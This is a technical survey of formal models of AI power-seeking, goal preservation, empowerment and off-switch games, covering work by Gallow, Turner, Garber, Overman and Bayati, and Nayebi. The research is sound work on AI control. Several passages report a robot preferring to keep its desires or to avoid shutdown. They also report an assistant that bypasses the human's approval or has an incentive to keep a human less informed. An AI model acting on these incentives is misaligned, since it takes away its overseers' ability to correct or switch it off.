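In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from narrower assumptions about an agent's desires and finds fewer of the familiar tendencies. He assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out. The values are independent, and their distributions are symmetric about the same mean. These conditions exclude the easily pleased robots and the ones that are hard to please. Given any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either.

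With three or more acts, the odds of choosing each act can differ. Suppose three doors each lead to a different room, and a lift stops at one of those rooms at random. If the robot cares only about which room it reaches, the lift can't be better than every door, because one of the doors leads to the best room. Gallow calls this a small-world decision. In a grand-world decision, each outcome includes the choice that led to it, so reaching a room by lift differs from reaching it through a door. A robot that likes surprises may then prefer the lift. Gallow argues that real agents face grand-world decisions, and proves that such an agent chooses any given act out of n with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 12.5% for four acts.

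The lift is still less likely than any one door to be the best option. Its expected value averages three outcomes, so it tends to be less extreme than the value of a single outcome, and the best of four options usually has an extreme value. If the values are independent draws from one normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for a door and about 0.58 for the lift, so the lift is best about 19% of the time and each door about 27%. Gallow describes this as a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias doesn't obviously favour survival or resources, and it may count against an agent improving its own mind, since the agent can't be sure what it would choose afterwards.

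Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. One favours keeping present desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose a robot can keep its desires and later choose between prizes A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. If it also cares whether its desires change, there are three possible outcomes, two of which involve keeping its desires. When the values of the outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible of Bostrom's convergent goals, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires it.

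The other bias favours choices that allow more choices later. If a robot has to take one of five prizes, and they appear one per day, the first prize is the best with probability 1/5, so the robot will wait on the first day with probability 4/5. Gallow shows that the bias holds both for an agent that commits to a complete plan and for one that predicts what it will choose at each later stage.

Gallow points out that this is not a bias towards staying alive. Suppose a robot can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. All else equal, a robot that commits to a plan is much more likely to play in the first round than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to many more choices.

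It is not quite a bias towards control either. In a grand-world description, outcomes count as different even if they differ only in what the agent chose. The keypad robot's key presses after Off have no effect, but if they count as differences between outcomes, Off leads to as many outcomes as On, and the robot is equally likely to choose either.

Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. A bias can make an act more likely than the alternatives without making it likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

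The assumption that values are independent is probably the least realistic, since an agent will usually value similar outcomes similarly. If the keypad robot cares only whether the screen is blank and how many 1s it shows, the eight histories after On reduce to four outcomes, so On is optimal with probability 4/5 instead of 8/9. If it cares only whether the screen is blank, the probability is 1/2.

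## What changes when the agent cannot see the whole state?

The lottery version of the theorems doesn't require an agent to see the state of its world, but it does require one set of lotteries to contain copies of another. Partial observability changes the lotteries the agent chooses between. A robot that wants to reach the workshop but can't tell which door leads there has to choose between lotteries, even if nothing in the building is random.

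### From hidden states to beliefs

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the standard treatment of such a robot. If it reacts only to its latest observation, it will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, so it needs some memory. It doesn't have to store its whole action-observation history. It can keep a belief state b, which gives each state of the world a probability, and update it at every step. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

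b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

T is the chance of moving from s to s′, O is the chance of observing o on arrival, and the sum runs over every state s the robot might have been in. Dividing by the overall chance of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In one example, a robot is somewhere in a row of four squares. The third has a star, and the others look identical. When the robot tries to move east or west, it goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, but stays where it is if a wall blocks it. The robot starts out equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares. If it moves east and sees no star, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the same thing happens again, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot can't tell the plain squares apart by looking,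 but seeing no star after a move makes it less likely that it started that move on the second square, because a move east from there would probably have reached the star.

The robot's current belief contains everything from its past that helps it predict the future. The belief can therefore serve as the state of a new MDP, the belief MDP, and an optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original POMDP. The reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the states, weighted by the probability the belief assigns to each state. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this seems to reward the robot for merely believing it is in a good state. But the robot can't gain by fooling itself if its model of the world is correct, because its beliefs then match the true probabilities.

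### Why beliefs can't swap rewards

A belief MDP is an MDP, but it has infinitely many states because each belief is a state. The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume finitely many states, so they do not apply to it directly. A robot that starts from a known belief and plans a fixed number of steps ahead can reach only finitely many beliefs, so the obstacle is minor in that case.

Averaging rewards causes more trouble, because the proofs swap the rewards of two states and count the result as another possible goal. Suppose the workshop is worth 1, the store 0 and being off 0.6. If the robot thinks it is equally likely to be in the workshop or the store, that belief is worth 0.5. Swapping this value with the off state's would make the belief worth 0.6 while the two rooms stayed at 1 and 0, and no reward function on states can do that. We could make the swap legitimate by attaching rewards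 directly to beliefs, but the possible goals would then include wanting to be exactly 50% sure of one's location.

The swaps therefore have to act on outcomes, and each copied lottery has to keep the same probabilities. This is sometimes possible even under uncertainty. Suppose a robot that submits to the switch ends up in one cupboard with probability 0.8 and in another with probability 0.2. If it stays on, it can have the workshop with probability 0.8 and the store with probability 0.2, or the reverse. Swapping the first cupboard with the workshop and the second with the store turns the shutdown lottery into the first of these, so staying on is optimal for at least half of every orbit. The second copy doesn't raise the guarantee to 2/3, because the swap that produces it moves the same two rooms.

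If being off is a single certain outcome and the robot can't be sure where any door leads, no relabelling can turn the certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the theorem guarantees nothing about staying on.

### Two doors and an unreliable sign

Suppose the robot values being off at x₀. It can instead go through one of two doors, which lead to rooms it values at x₁ and x₂. It knows how much it values each room but not which door leads to which room, and both arrangements are equally likely. A sign points to the door of the better room with probability q, between 1/2 and 1. The values x₀, x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

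If the robot stays on, it should follow the sign. It then expects

q · (the larger of x₁ and x₂) + (1 − q) · (the smaller)

Because x₀ is uniform, the chance that it falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number. The chance that staying on is optimal is therefore the average of the expression above. The larger of two draws averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3, which gives

2q/3 + (1 − q)/3 = (1 + q)/3

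With a perfect sign, this is 2/3, the same as for a robot that sees everything. It is 0.6 with a sign that is right 80% of the time, and 1/2 with a worthless sign.

The individual orbits change more than the average does, and with an imperfect sign some of them no longer favour staying on. Each orbit consists of the six ways to assign three different values to the two rooms and the off state. The robot should submit if off gets the highest value and stay on if off gets the lowest. If off gets the middle value, the choice depends on where that value lies between the other two. When q is 0.8 and the values are 0, 0.1 and 1, staying on is optimal for 2/3 of the orbit. When they are 0, 0.9 and 1, the robot would rather have a certain 0.9 than an 80% chance of 1, so staying on is optimal for only 1/3.

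The remaining result is about an assumed distribution of goals. The 2/3 figure for a perfect sign holds when values are drawn independently from any continuous distribution, but the lower figures depend on the distribution being uniform. When the sign is worthless, the robot in effect compares a certain outcome with a gamble, and Gallow showed that independent, symmetrically distributed values favour neither. Skewed values can favour shutdown. If each outcome is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, a robot with a worthless sign strictly prefers being off 17% of the time and a door 10% of the time.

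Adding rooms helps a robot that can find them. Suppose there are n rooms behind n doors, and a sign that fails to point to the best room is equally likely to point to any of the others. By the same method, staying on is optimal with probability

n(1 + q) / (2(n + 1))

A perfect sign gives the familiar n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as the number of rooms grows. For any fixed q below 1, the limit is (1 + q)/2. With 100 rooms and a sign that is right half the time, the figure is 74%, compared with 99% for a perfect sign. With no useful sign, it is 1/2 however many rooms there are. The very strong tendencies in large environments such as Pac-Man therefore depend on the player being able to find the outcome it wants among thousands.

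### An incentive to find out

Partial observability also creates an incentive that an agent that sees the whole state does not have. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the value of following any fixed plan is linear in the agent's belief. The optimal value at each belief is the highest of these lines, so its graph is convex, meaning it can sag in the middle but never bulge upwards.

Let b be the robot's probability that the workshop is behind the left door, and keep the values of 1 for the workshop, 0 for the store and 0.6 for being off. The optimal value is the largest of 0.6, b and 1 − b. Without a sign, b is 0.5, so the robot submits and gets 0.6. After the robot reads a sign that is right 80% of the time, b is 0.8 or 0.2, and its expected value is 0.8 in both cases.

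The robot's possible beliefs after reading the sign always average to its belief before reading. With a convex value function, the average value after reading can't be lower than the value before. Free information therefore never has negative expected value for a lone agent that maximises expected utility, a result usually associated with the statisticians David Blackwell and I. J. Good. The information can have zero value, as it would if being off were worth 0.9, because the robot would then submit no matter what the sign showed.

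In the model with uniform values, a perfect sign strictly benefits the 2/3 of goals that rank some room above being off and makes no difference to the rest. This tendency weakens quickly when gathering information reduces reward. If reading the sign reduces reward by 0.1, only about 41% of goals favour reading it. In a POMDP the reduction is often implicit, since Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. For example, stopping to ask the way delays a robot's arrival, while driving forward may also inform it, if it crashes and learns that it was in a dead end.

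The incentive can also delay shutdown. Suppose a free sign will appear at the next step and the robot can still submit to shutdown then on the same terms. No goal makes it strictly better to submit at once, because the robot can wait, ignore the sign and submit anyway. This gives the robot a reason to wait, but what it learns may then lead it to choose shutdown. For example, if it doesn't know whether the caretaker stores or scraps robots that are off, evidence that the caretaker stores them could make being off its best option.

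The result requires that acquiring the information uses up nothing the agent values and does not otherwise change the outcomes. The agent must also update correctly, not value ignorance for its own sake, and later use the information as its earlier self would have wanted.

Gallow describes an agent that gives up resources to avoid information because the last condition fails. The agent wants only paperclips and faces two choices. First, it can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing a prediction about its second choice, which is whether to hand over one paperclip. An infallible predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over. If the agent hears the prediction, it will know whether it has received the 100 and have no reason to give up another paperclip, so it will refuse. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If the agent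 doesn't hear the prediction and treats its own choice as evidence of what the predictor did, it will hand over the paperclip and finish with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. An agent that plans around its own later choices therefore gives up the 90. An agent that can commit to a plan hears the prediction, hands over the one paperclip anyway and keeps 99.

The predictor in this case makes the environment depend on the agent's decision procedure in a way that an ordinary POMDP does not allow. A human with private information raises different questions.

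### When different pasts look alike

In the two-door building, partial observability weakened the robot's tendency to stay on. Turner's remark about reversible laws describes the opposite case, where partial observability preserves a tendency that the agent would lose if it could see the whole state.

"Reversible" must mean here that the next state determines both the previous state and the action, so that every sequence of actions ends in a different state. This is a stronger condition than being able to undo each move. Every turn of a Rubik's cube can be undone, but many sequences of turns produce the same pattern. Under the stronger condition, every first action leads to the same number of possible final states, so no first action is optimal for more goals than another.

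The keypad robot's presses after Off might leave traces in the warmth of the keys. Each choice can then lead to eight different complete final states. If the robot values these states independently, On is optimal with probability 1/2. If its goal depends only on what it sees on the screen, the probability is still 8/9.

The change comes from the goal, not from limited sight alone. Suppose the robot can see only the screen, but its goal still depends on the complete state, including the warmth of the keys. If it knows the starting state and the laws, it can choose its presses to reach any of the sixteen final states without seeing them, and the probability is still 1/2. Rewards in POMDPs usually depend on hidden states in this way.

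The sensors must also merge more outcomes after Off than after On. If the screen breaks and stays blank after either choice, both produce the same single observation history, so no goal over observations favours one over the other.

### Measuring options by what an agent can sense

Researchers have also tried to measure an agent's options without mentioning goals at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, review a measure of how much an agent can influence what its own sensors will later register. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions A to later sensor readings S:

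max I(S; A)

I is mutual information, the average number of bits the readings provide about the actions, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. If the actions fully determine the readings, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. A robot that can choose between two rooms and recognise each on arrival has 1 bit of empowerment.

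An agent that knows less has less empowerment, much as it had a weaker tendency to stay on. Salge and colleagues report that empowerment averaged over what the agent knows can't rise when that knowledge becomes coarser. In the two-door building, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment with a perfect sign, about 0.28 bits with a sign that is right 80% of the time, and none with a worthless sign or when it is off. POWER gives a similar ranking if we extend it to this case by averaging the best value the robot can expect given what it knows. With uniformly distributed values, a robot that has to pick a room blindly averages 1/2, the same as a robot that is off.

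The two measures diverge if the robot knows the way but its camera fails as it goes through the door. It can still reach its favourite room, so it averages 2/3, but its empowerment is zero because every room now produces the same reading. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death and say that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid death. That drive comes from the choice of objective, so it doesn't show that agents with other goals would share it. They also note that an empowerment maximiser won't seek out a state its designers want if empowerment there is low.

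In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the choice of sensor determines which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control, so the sensor functions partly as a goal. The model also adds sensor noise to keep the channel capacity finite. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) interprets empowerment as how well an agent's control signals can later be distinguished using imperfect sensors.

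Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment even for agents that see everything, because it depends on how many steps ahead the modeller looks. If a robot starts in a hall, visits one of two rooms on every odd step and returns to the hall on every even step, its empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0 as the modeller looks further ahead. POWER, by contrast, settles to a limit as the agent becomes more patient.

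Empowerment can also fail to count the combinations of choices available to an agent. Suppose a robot takes one of two corridors and then enters one of two rooms. In one building each corridor leads to its own room, and in another each leads to both. Looking one or two steps ahead, the robot can reach two places in either building, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both. But only the second building always lets it combine the highest-reward corridor with the highest-reward room. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best total over the two steps averages 1.23 in the first building and 1.33 in the second. Measuring the channel from actions to whole trajectories, as Turner and colleagues suggest, would give 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second.

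A version of empowerment based on trajectories still doesn't account for which differences matter to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways for a robot to assist a person who has one of four goals. In the first, the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps, but can't reach any of the goals. There are 8³ possible trajectories, so the person has 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any goal with certainty, but has only 3.7 bits. Whether POWER agrees with empowerment depends on the distribution of goals. If the goals are the four candidates, the first arrangement is worthless, but if they include every pattern of switches, it can score well.

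Even without such irrelevant switches, the measures often rank states differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes. One of their scores depends on how likely the best action for each outcome is to produce it, averaged over the five outcomes. A higher average gives a higher score, so the score ranks states as POWER would if each goal rewarded a single outcome. The rank correlation between this score and empowerment averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

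## Will an agent accept being switched off when it and the human know different things?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has an incentive to leave its off-switch working. Unlike the robots in the models so far, which knew their own goals even when they couldn't see the whole state, this robot pursues a human's goal and is unsure what that goal is. The human's choice to use the switch or not therefore gives the robot evidence about its own payoff.

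Suppose the robot could clear some old boxes out of the store, with a payoff of u for both the robot and the caretaker. The robot can disable its switch and act, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer, which means waiting for the caretaker to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

A rational caretaker who knows u lets the robot go ahead only when u is positive. The three choices are then worth

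- E[u] for acting
- E[max(u, 0)] for waiting
- 0 for switching itself off

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about u. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. For example, the boxes may be equally likely to hold rubbish, which makes u = +4, or papers that the caretaker needs, which makes u = −2. Acting is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 2, because the robot gets 4 half the time and 0 otherwise.

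The caretaker has the same role as the free sign in the two-door building, but also makes the decision. The robot loses nothing by letting the caretaker decide because they share the same payoff, though a robot with a different payoff might lose a lot.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the caretaker makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 4(1 − e) if the boxes hold rubbish and −2e if they hold papers, which averages 2 − 3e. Acting is still worth 1, so the robot should wait only if e is below 1/3.

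More generally, let G be the average of max(u, 0) and L the average of max(−u, 0). Acting is worth G − L and waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eL, so waiting is better than acting when

e < L / (G + L)

In the example, G is 2 and L is 1. If the robot is certain that the action is good, L is 0 and any chance of error makes acting strictly better than waiting. Greater uncertainty favors waiting. If u is +10 or −8 at even odds, acting is still worth 1, but the robot should wait as long as e is below 4/9.

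Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance between too little uncertainty, which gives a robot less reason to defer to a human it knows to be irrational, and too much, which gives it a strong incentive to wait but makes it too inefficient to be useful.

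*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines where the robot's uncertainty comes from. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the human sends a list of choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses them to estimate the human's utilities. The robot then implements a new option, keeps the status quo or defers to the human. The human's choices are noisy, and mistakes are more likely when two options are close in value.

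If the human is rational, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives. If the human's choices are noisy and the robot has no uncertainty about the utilities, deferring is never optimal, because the human can only turn a good decision into a bad one. When there is both noise and uncertainty, whether the robot should defer depends on how large each is. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept a range of estimates of the utilities sometimes deferred, but a robot that kept only its single best estimate never did, even though that estimate could be wrong.

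### Three more conditions

The original result also assumes that the robot's payoff exactly matches the human's. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Ryan Carey (2018) with relaxing this assumption. A mismatch can arise if the designers give the robot a wrong model of what the human might want. Suppose they overlook the possibility of papers, and the robot believes that clearing the boxes is worth either +4 or +1. It is still uncertain which, but L is 0, so it has nothing useful to learn from the caretaker and will treat any use of the switch as a mistake.

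Garber and colleagues report that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that asking for human feedback must also carry no penalty. If asking the caretaker carries a penalty of c, waiting is worth 2 − 3e − c, and the robot should wait only if 3e + c is less than 1. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when messages carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. They advise people who want to keep control not to penalise the robot for asking.

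In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth questions assumptions about how the robot makes decisions, including the assumption that it must value learning. These assumptions matter little in the box example if the caretaker never errs, because waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives whatever the boxes contain. They matter more if the caretaker can err. A robot that judges each choice by its worst possible outcome would then switch itself off, since acting and waiting could both lead to −2.

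### Choices between incomparable options

A human may also look error-prone without making any errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a human with several utility functions and no fixed way of trading them off. Suppose the caretaker cares about tidiness and quiet. Clearing the store now scores 3 for tidiness and 1 for quiet, while leaving it alone scores 1 for tidiness and 2 for quiet. Neither option is better in both respects, so the caretaker may consider them incomparable.

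If the robot insists on an answer, the caretaker has to give tidiness some weight w and quiet the remaining 1 − w. Clearing the store then scores 1 + 2w and leaving it scores 2 − w, so clearing scores higher if w is above 1/3. If w varies around 1/3 from day to day, the robot will see the caretaker contradict earlier choices for no apparent reason. If it also ignores its own uncertainty, it will never defer. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models in this way, by making people choose between two answers.

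To fix this, they let the human say that two options are incomparable and give the robot a separate payoff for each of the human's utilities. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better. In the example, though, acting isn't dominated either, so nothing in the model requires the robot to wait. Acting gives the payoffs (3, 1), and deferring gives (1, 2) because the model keeps the status quo unless the new option is clearly better.

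### When each side has private information

Garber and colleagues drop the original game's assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their game, the human and an AI assistant each receive an observation that may reveal part of the state. The assistant then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human decides whether the action goes ahead. The human is rational, and both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, the human and assistant policies that together give the highest expected payoff.

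In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files and the assistant has obtained code to do it. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows only the version and the assistant knows only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

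| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A human with version 1.0 faces +3 or −5 at even odds, which averages −1, so the human refuses. With version 2.0 the average is +2, so the human agrees. The expected payoff is therefore 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting for the human's decision only if the code is modern. Legacy code then always runs, with a payoff of +3 or −1. Modern code runs only on version 2.0, with a payoff of +5, and the payoff is 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. A rational human and an assistant with the same payoff therefore do best if the assistant bypasses the human half the time.

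The assistant acts because the human would give the wrong answer about legacy code. The human can't see the code, so they refuse on version 1.0, where legacy code works, and agree on version 2.0, where it doesn't. Both answers are rational given what the human knows.

The original result survives if one side's observation is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing about the state to what the other side's observation shows. If the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always waits, and if the human's is redundant, there is one in which the assistant never waits. Neither side has to know the full state. The better-informed side can make every decision because the other side knows nothing that could correct it.

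### Why a better-informed human may decide less often

It is tempting to conclude that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, will always lead to more deference. Garber and colleagues prove that neither is true. In a variant of their game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
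| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only the first digit of the version, so the assistant should always wait. The human agrees when the version is 2.0 and refuses for the other two, so the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the human can see the full version number, it becomes worthwhile for them to agree on version 1.1 too, because type B code gains 3 there. But the human still can't see the type of code, so they would also agree to type A code on version 1.1, which loses 2. Summed over the three versions, the payoff from asking about type A code therefore falls from 3 to 1, while running it without asking yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The assistant should therefore run type A code at once and ask only about type B. This raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, whereas asking every time would raise it only to 7/6.

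More information can make the assistant wait either more often or less often, but it can't lower the payoff of the optimal policy pair. Garber and colleagues derive this payoff result from an earlier theorem about games with common interests, which extends the result that free information never hurts a lone agent who maximises expected utility. The comparison needs a careful definition of "less information", because noise in one player's observation can reveal something about the other's.

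Waiting can also act as a signal. In the File Deletion Game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks a question. But the surprising results don't depend on such inferences, because Garber and colleagues also obtain them with a human who never considers why the assistant is asking.

Giving such a human more information can even reduce the payoff. Suppose type A code is worth −6, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and type B code is worth 0, +3 and +3. If the human sees only the first digit, the assistant can run type B code without asking and ask about type A code, which the human will allow only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is 3/2. If the human sees the full number, they also allow type A code on version 1.1, because the average value of the two types there is positive, and the expected payoff falls to 7/6. Garber and colleagues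 note that an assistant could therefore have an incentive to keep such a human less informed. A human who realised that the assistant asks only about type A code would refuse on version 1.1, and the expected payoff would return to 3/2.

### What communication changes

In all these examples, the human and the assistant cannot communicate. Garber and colleagues add a round in which each sends the other one message, with no direct effect on payoffs, before either acts. If the assistant has enough different messages to report everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always waits. If the human can report everything they have observed, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits.

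In the File Deletion Game, one bit of communication is enough for the assistant to defer to the human without lowering the payoff. If the assistant reports the type of code, the human can allow it exactly when it matches the version, which gives a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the human reports the version instead, the assistant can get the same payoff without asking. With full communication, the assistant therefore loses nothing by deferring, but whether it needs to defer depends on which side reports to the other.

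Limited communication has no such regular effect on how often the assistant waits. For any number of messages available to the assistant, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which adding one more takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the human fewer messages can also make the assistant wait less. As with observations, more messages never lower the best achievable payoff. Garber and colleagues prove that such games exist but leave open how often similar situations arise in practice.

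### Is it bad to bypass the human?

In the File Deletion Game, the human and the assistant receive the same payoff, and the human gains 3/4 on average when the assistant stops asking about legacy code. By that measure, an assistant that always asked first would serve the human less well.

However, the game assumes that the human places no value on being asked, so the payoff from running the code is the same whether or not the human approved it. If the human valued each request for permission at more than 1.5, always waiting would be better. More broadly, Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may be only the closest match to what the human acts to maximise, and that people's full preferences may be too complex for it to capture. Avoiding shutdown to maximise such a function may then be a cause for concern.

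The assistant also has to read its information correctly. Suppose it misreads the type of code with probability m but follows the policy that would be optimal if it never misread the type. The expected payoff falls to 7/4 − 2m, which is worse than always waiting if m is above 3/8. A designer who knew about the errors could choose a different policy, but an assistant that was overconfident in its reading would bypass the human and leave the human worse off.

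In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) look for conditions that guarantee the human is no worse off whenever a machine gains by acting alone. Their game lasts many rounds, and both players see the state. In each round, a trained system that nobody can alter proposes an action. The machine's control layer chooses whether to "play" or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the machine asks and the human oversees.

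The paper's main theorem requires the game to have a potential function, a shared quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes policy. The human's value is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the machine's policy. The theorem also requires that this remainder doesn't fall when the machine switches from asking to playing. If the switch raises the machine's value by 2, it raises the potential by 2, and the human gains at least 2. Without the second condition, the remainder could fall by 3 and leave the human worse off by 1. The theorem therefore excludes cases where the human benefits from being asked in a way that the potential doesn't capture.

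Both conditions hold if the two players have the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial. Overman and Bayati also prove approximate versions. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the machine gains. For κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 4, while a reward of 1 at every step totals 10 after discounting.

They also consider a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions and charges a little for asking and overseeing. If any safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is an equilibrium among safe policies. But it may not be the only equilibrium of the full game. In one of their experiments, an unsafe action costs 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If we leave out later rounds and a small charge per step, the shared payoffs in a state where the proposed action is unsafe are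 as follows:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Machine asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Both do far better when the machine asks and the human oversees, but it is also a Nash equilibrium for the machine to play and the human to trust, because asking only helps if the human oversees and overseeing only helps if the machine asks. The general guarantee that independent learners reach an equilibrium doesn't ensure that they reach the better one. Garber and colleagues study optimal policy pairs, which exclude the worse equilibrium by definition.

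The learners in the experiment found the safe equilibrium. The task was to cross a 10-by-12 grid after the researchers added lava to the route that the original system had learned. The simulated human could intervene only by substituting a random safe move. The rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and both players eventually intervened 28.2% of the time. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models on 144 tasks involving tools such as email and smart locks. The models again learned to coordinate on asking and overseeing at risky steps. One of the models played the human, so this experiment doesn't show how people would respond.

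### Rewarding deference directly

In all these models, whether the agent defers depends on how much deferring adds to a payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead rewards the agent for deferring. A corrigible agent accepts correction. Nayebi uses five criteria from Nate Soares and colleagues: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent a shutdown, doesn't cause one, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

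Nayebi first argues that no single reward function can guarantee all five criteria across a class of POMDPs. In these environments, the agent gets 0 reward forever once it is off, some catastrophic states have positive rewards, and the agent can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. The agent therefore avoids shutdown whenever it expects more than 0 reward from staying on, and it always prefers to tamper with its rewards. Both behaviours depend on these chosen rewards, so the result doesn't apply to every POMDP.

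The proposed agent adds up five weighted scores. One gives it +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. The other four reward it for keeping the switch working, telling the truth, having little effect on how well other goals could be achieved, and doing the ordinary task. The task payoff stays between −B and B for some bound B. The weights prevent a gain on a less important score from outweighing a loss on a more important one.

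For example, let B be 5 and the weights 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises the first part of the total by 46. At worst, it lowers the truthfulness part by 24, the low-impact part by 11 and the task part by 10, or 45 altogether. The agent therefore waits whatever it and the human know, even if the human makes mistakes.

In the File Deletion Game without messages, this agent would get a task payoff of 1 instead of 7/4. Nayebi's version lets the agent send messages, so it could truthfully report the type of code and get 2, if the report counts as low-impact. The score for waiting guarantees that the agent defers, but communication can remove the resulting loss in task payoff.

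Nayebi also proves that deference alone doesn't make the agent beneficial. If a careless human approves an action worth −2 when being off is worth −1, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm. To guarantee a benefit in the one-round game, Nayebi assumes that being off is not harmful on average and that the human refuses whenever the action is expected to be worse than being off.

Benavoli and colleagues show that a finite bonus for following the human's instruction to shut down or carry on can fail when task payoffs add up. A bonus of 10 outweighs one task worth 5, but not three such tasks. They recommend giving the instruction absolute priority, so that no total task payoff can outweigh it. Nayebi keeps finite weights and runs into a similar difficulty when extending the game to many rounds.

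### Many rounds and new agents

In the longer game, the agent remembers everything it has seen and done and can launch new agents. A number between 0 and 1 tracks the gradual loss of human control. The agent must not raise the expected value of this number above what it would be if the agent did nothing, and every agent it launches must obey the same rules.

Nayebi proves that the agent never violates the rules if it has learned the scores perfectly, plans perfectly and has large enough gaps between its weights. The gaps must outweigh anything that could happen in later rounds, so the agent has to discount the future heavily. According to the proof's appendix, suitable weights exist only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3 or some lower limit. Otherwise, the proof relies on clipping rewards.

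The stated conditions are stricter. The gap that protects low impact can't exceed the weight on low impact. The allowance for later rounds is more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights, each of which is at least as large as the weight on low impact. The gap can therefore exceed the allowance only if γ is below 1/9, which means that a reward in the next round counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now.

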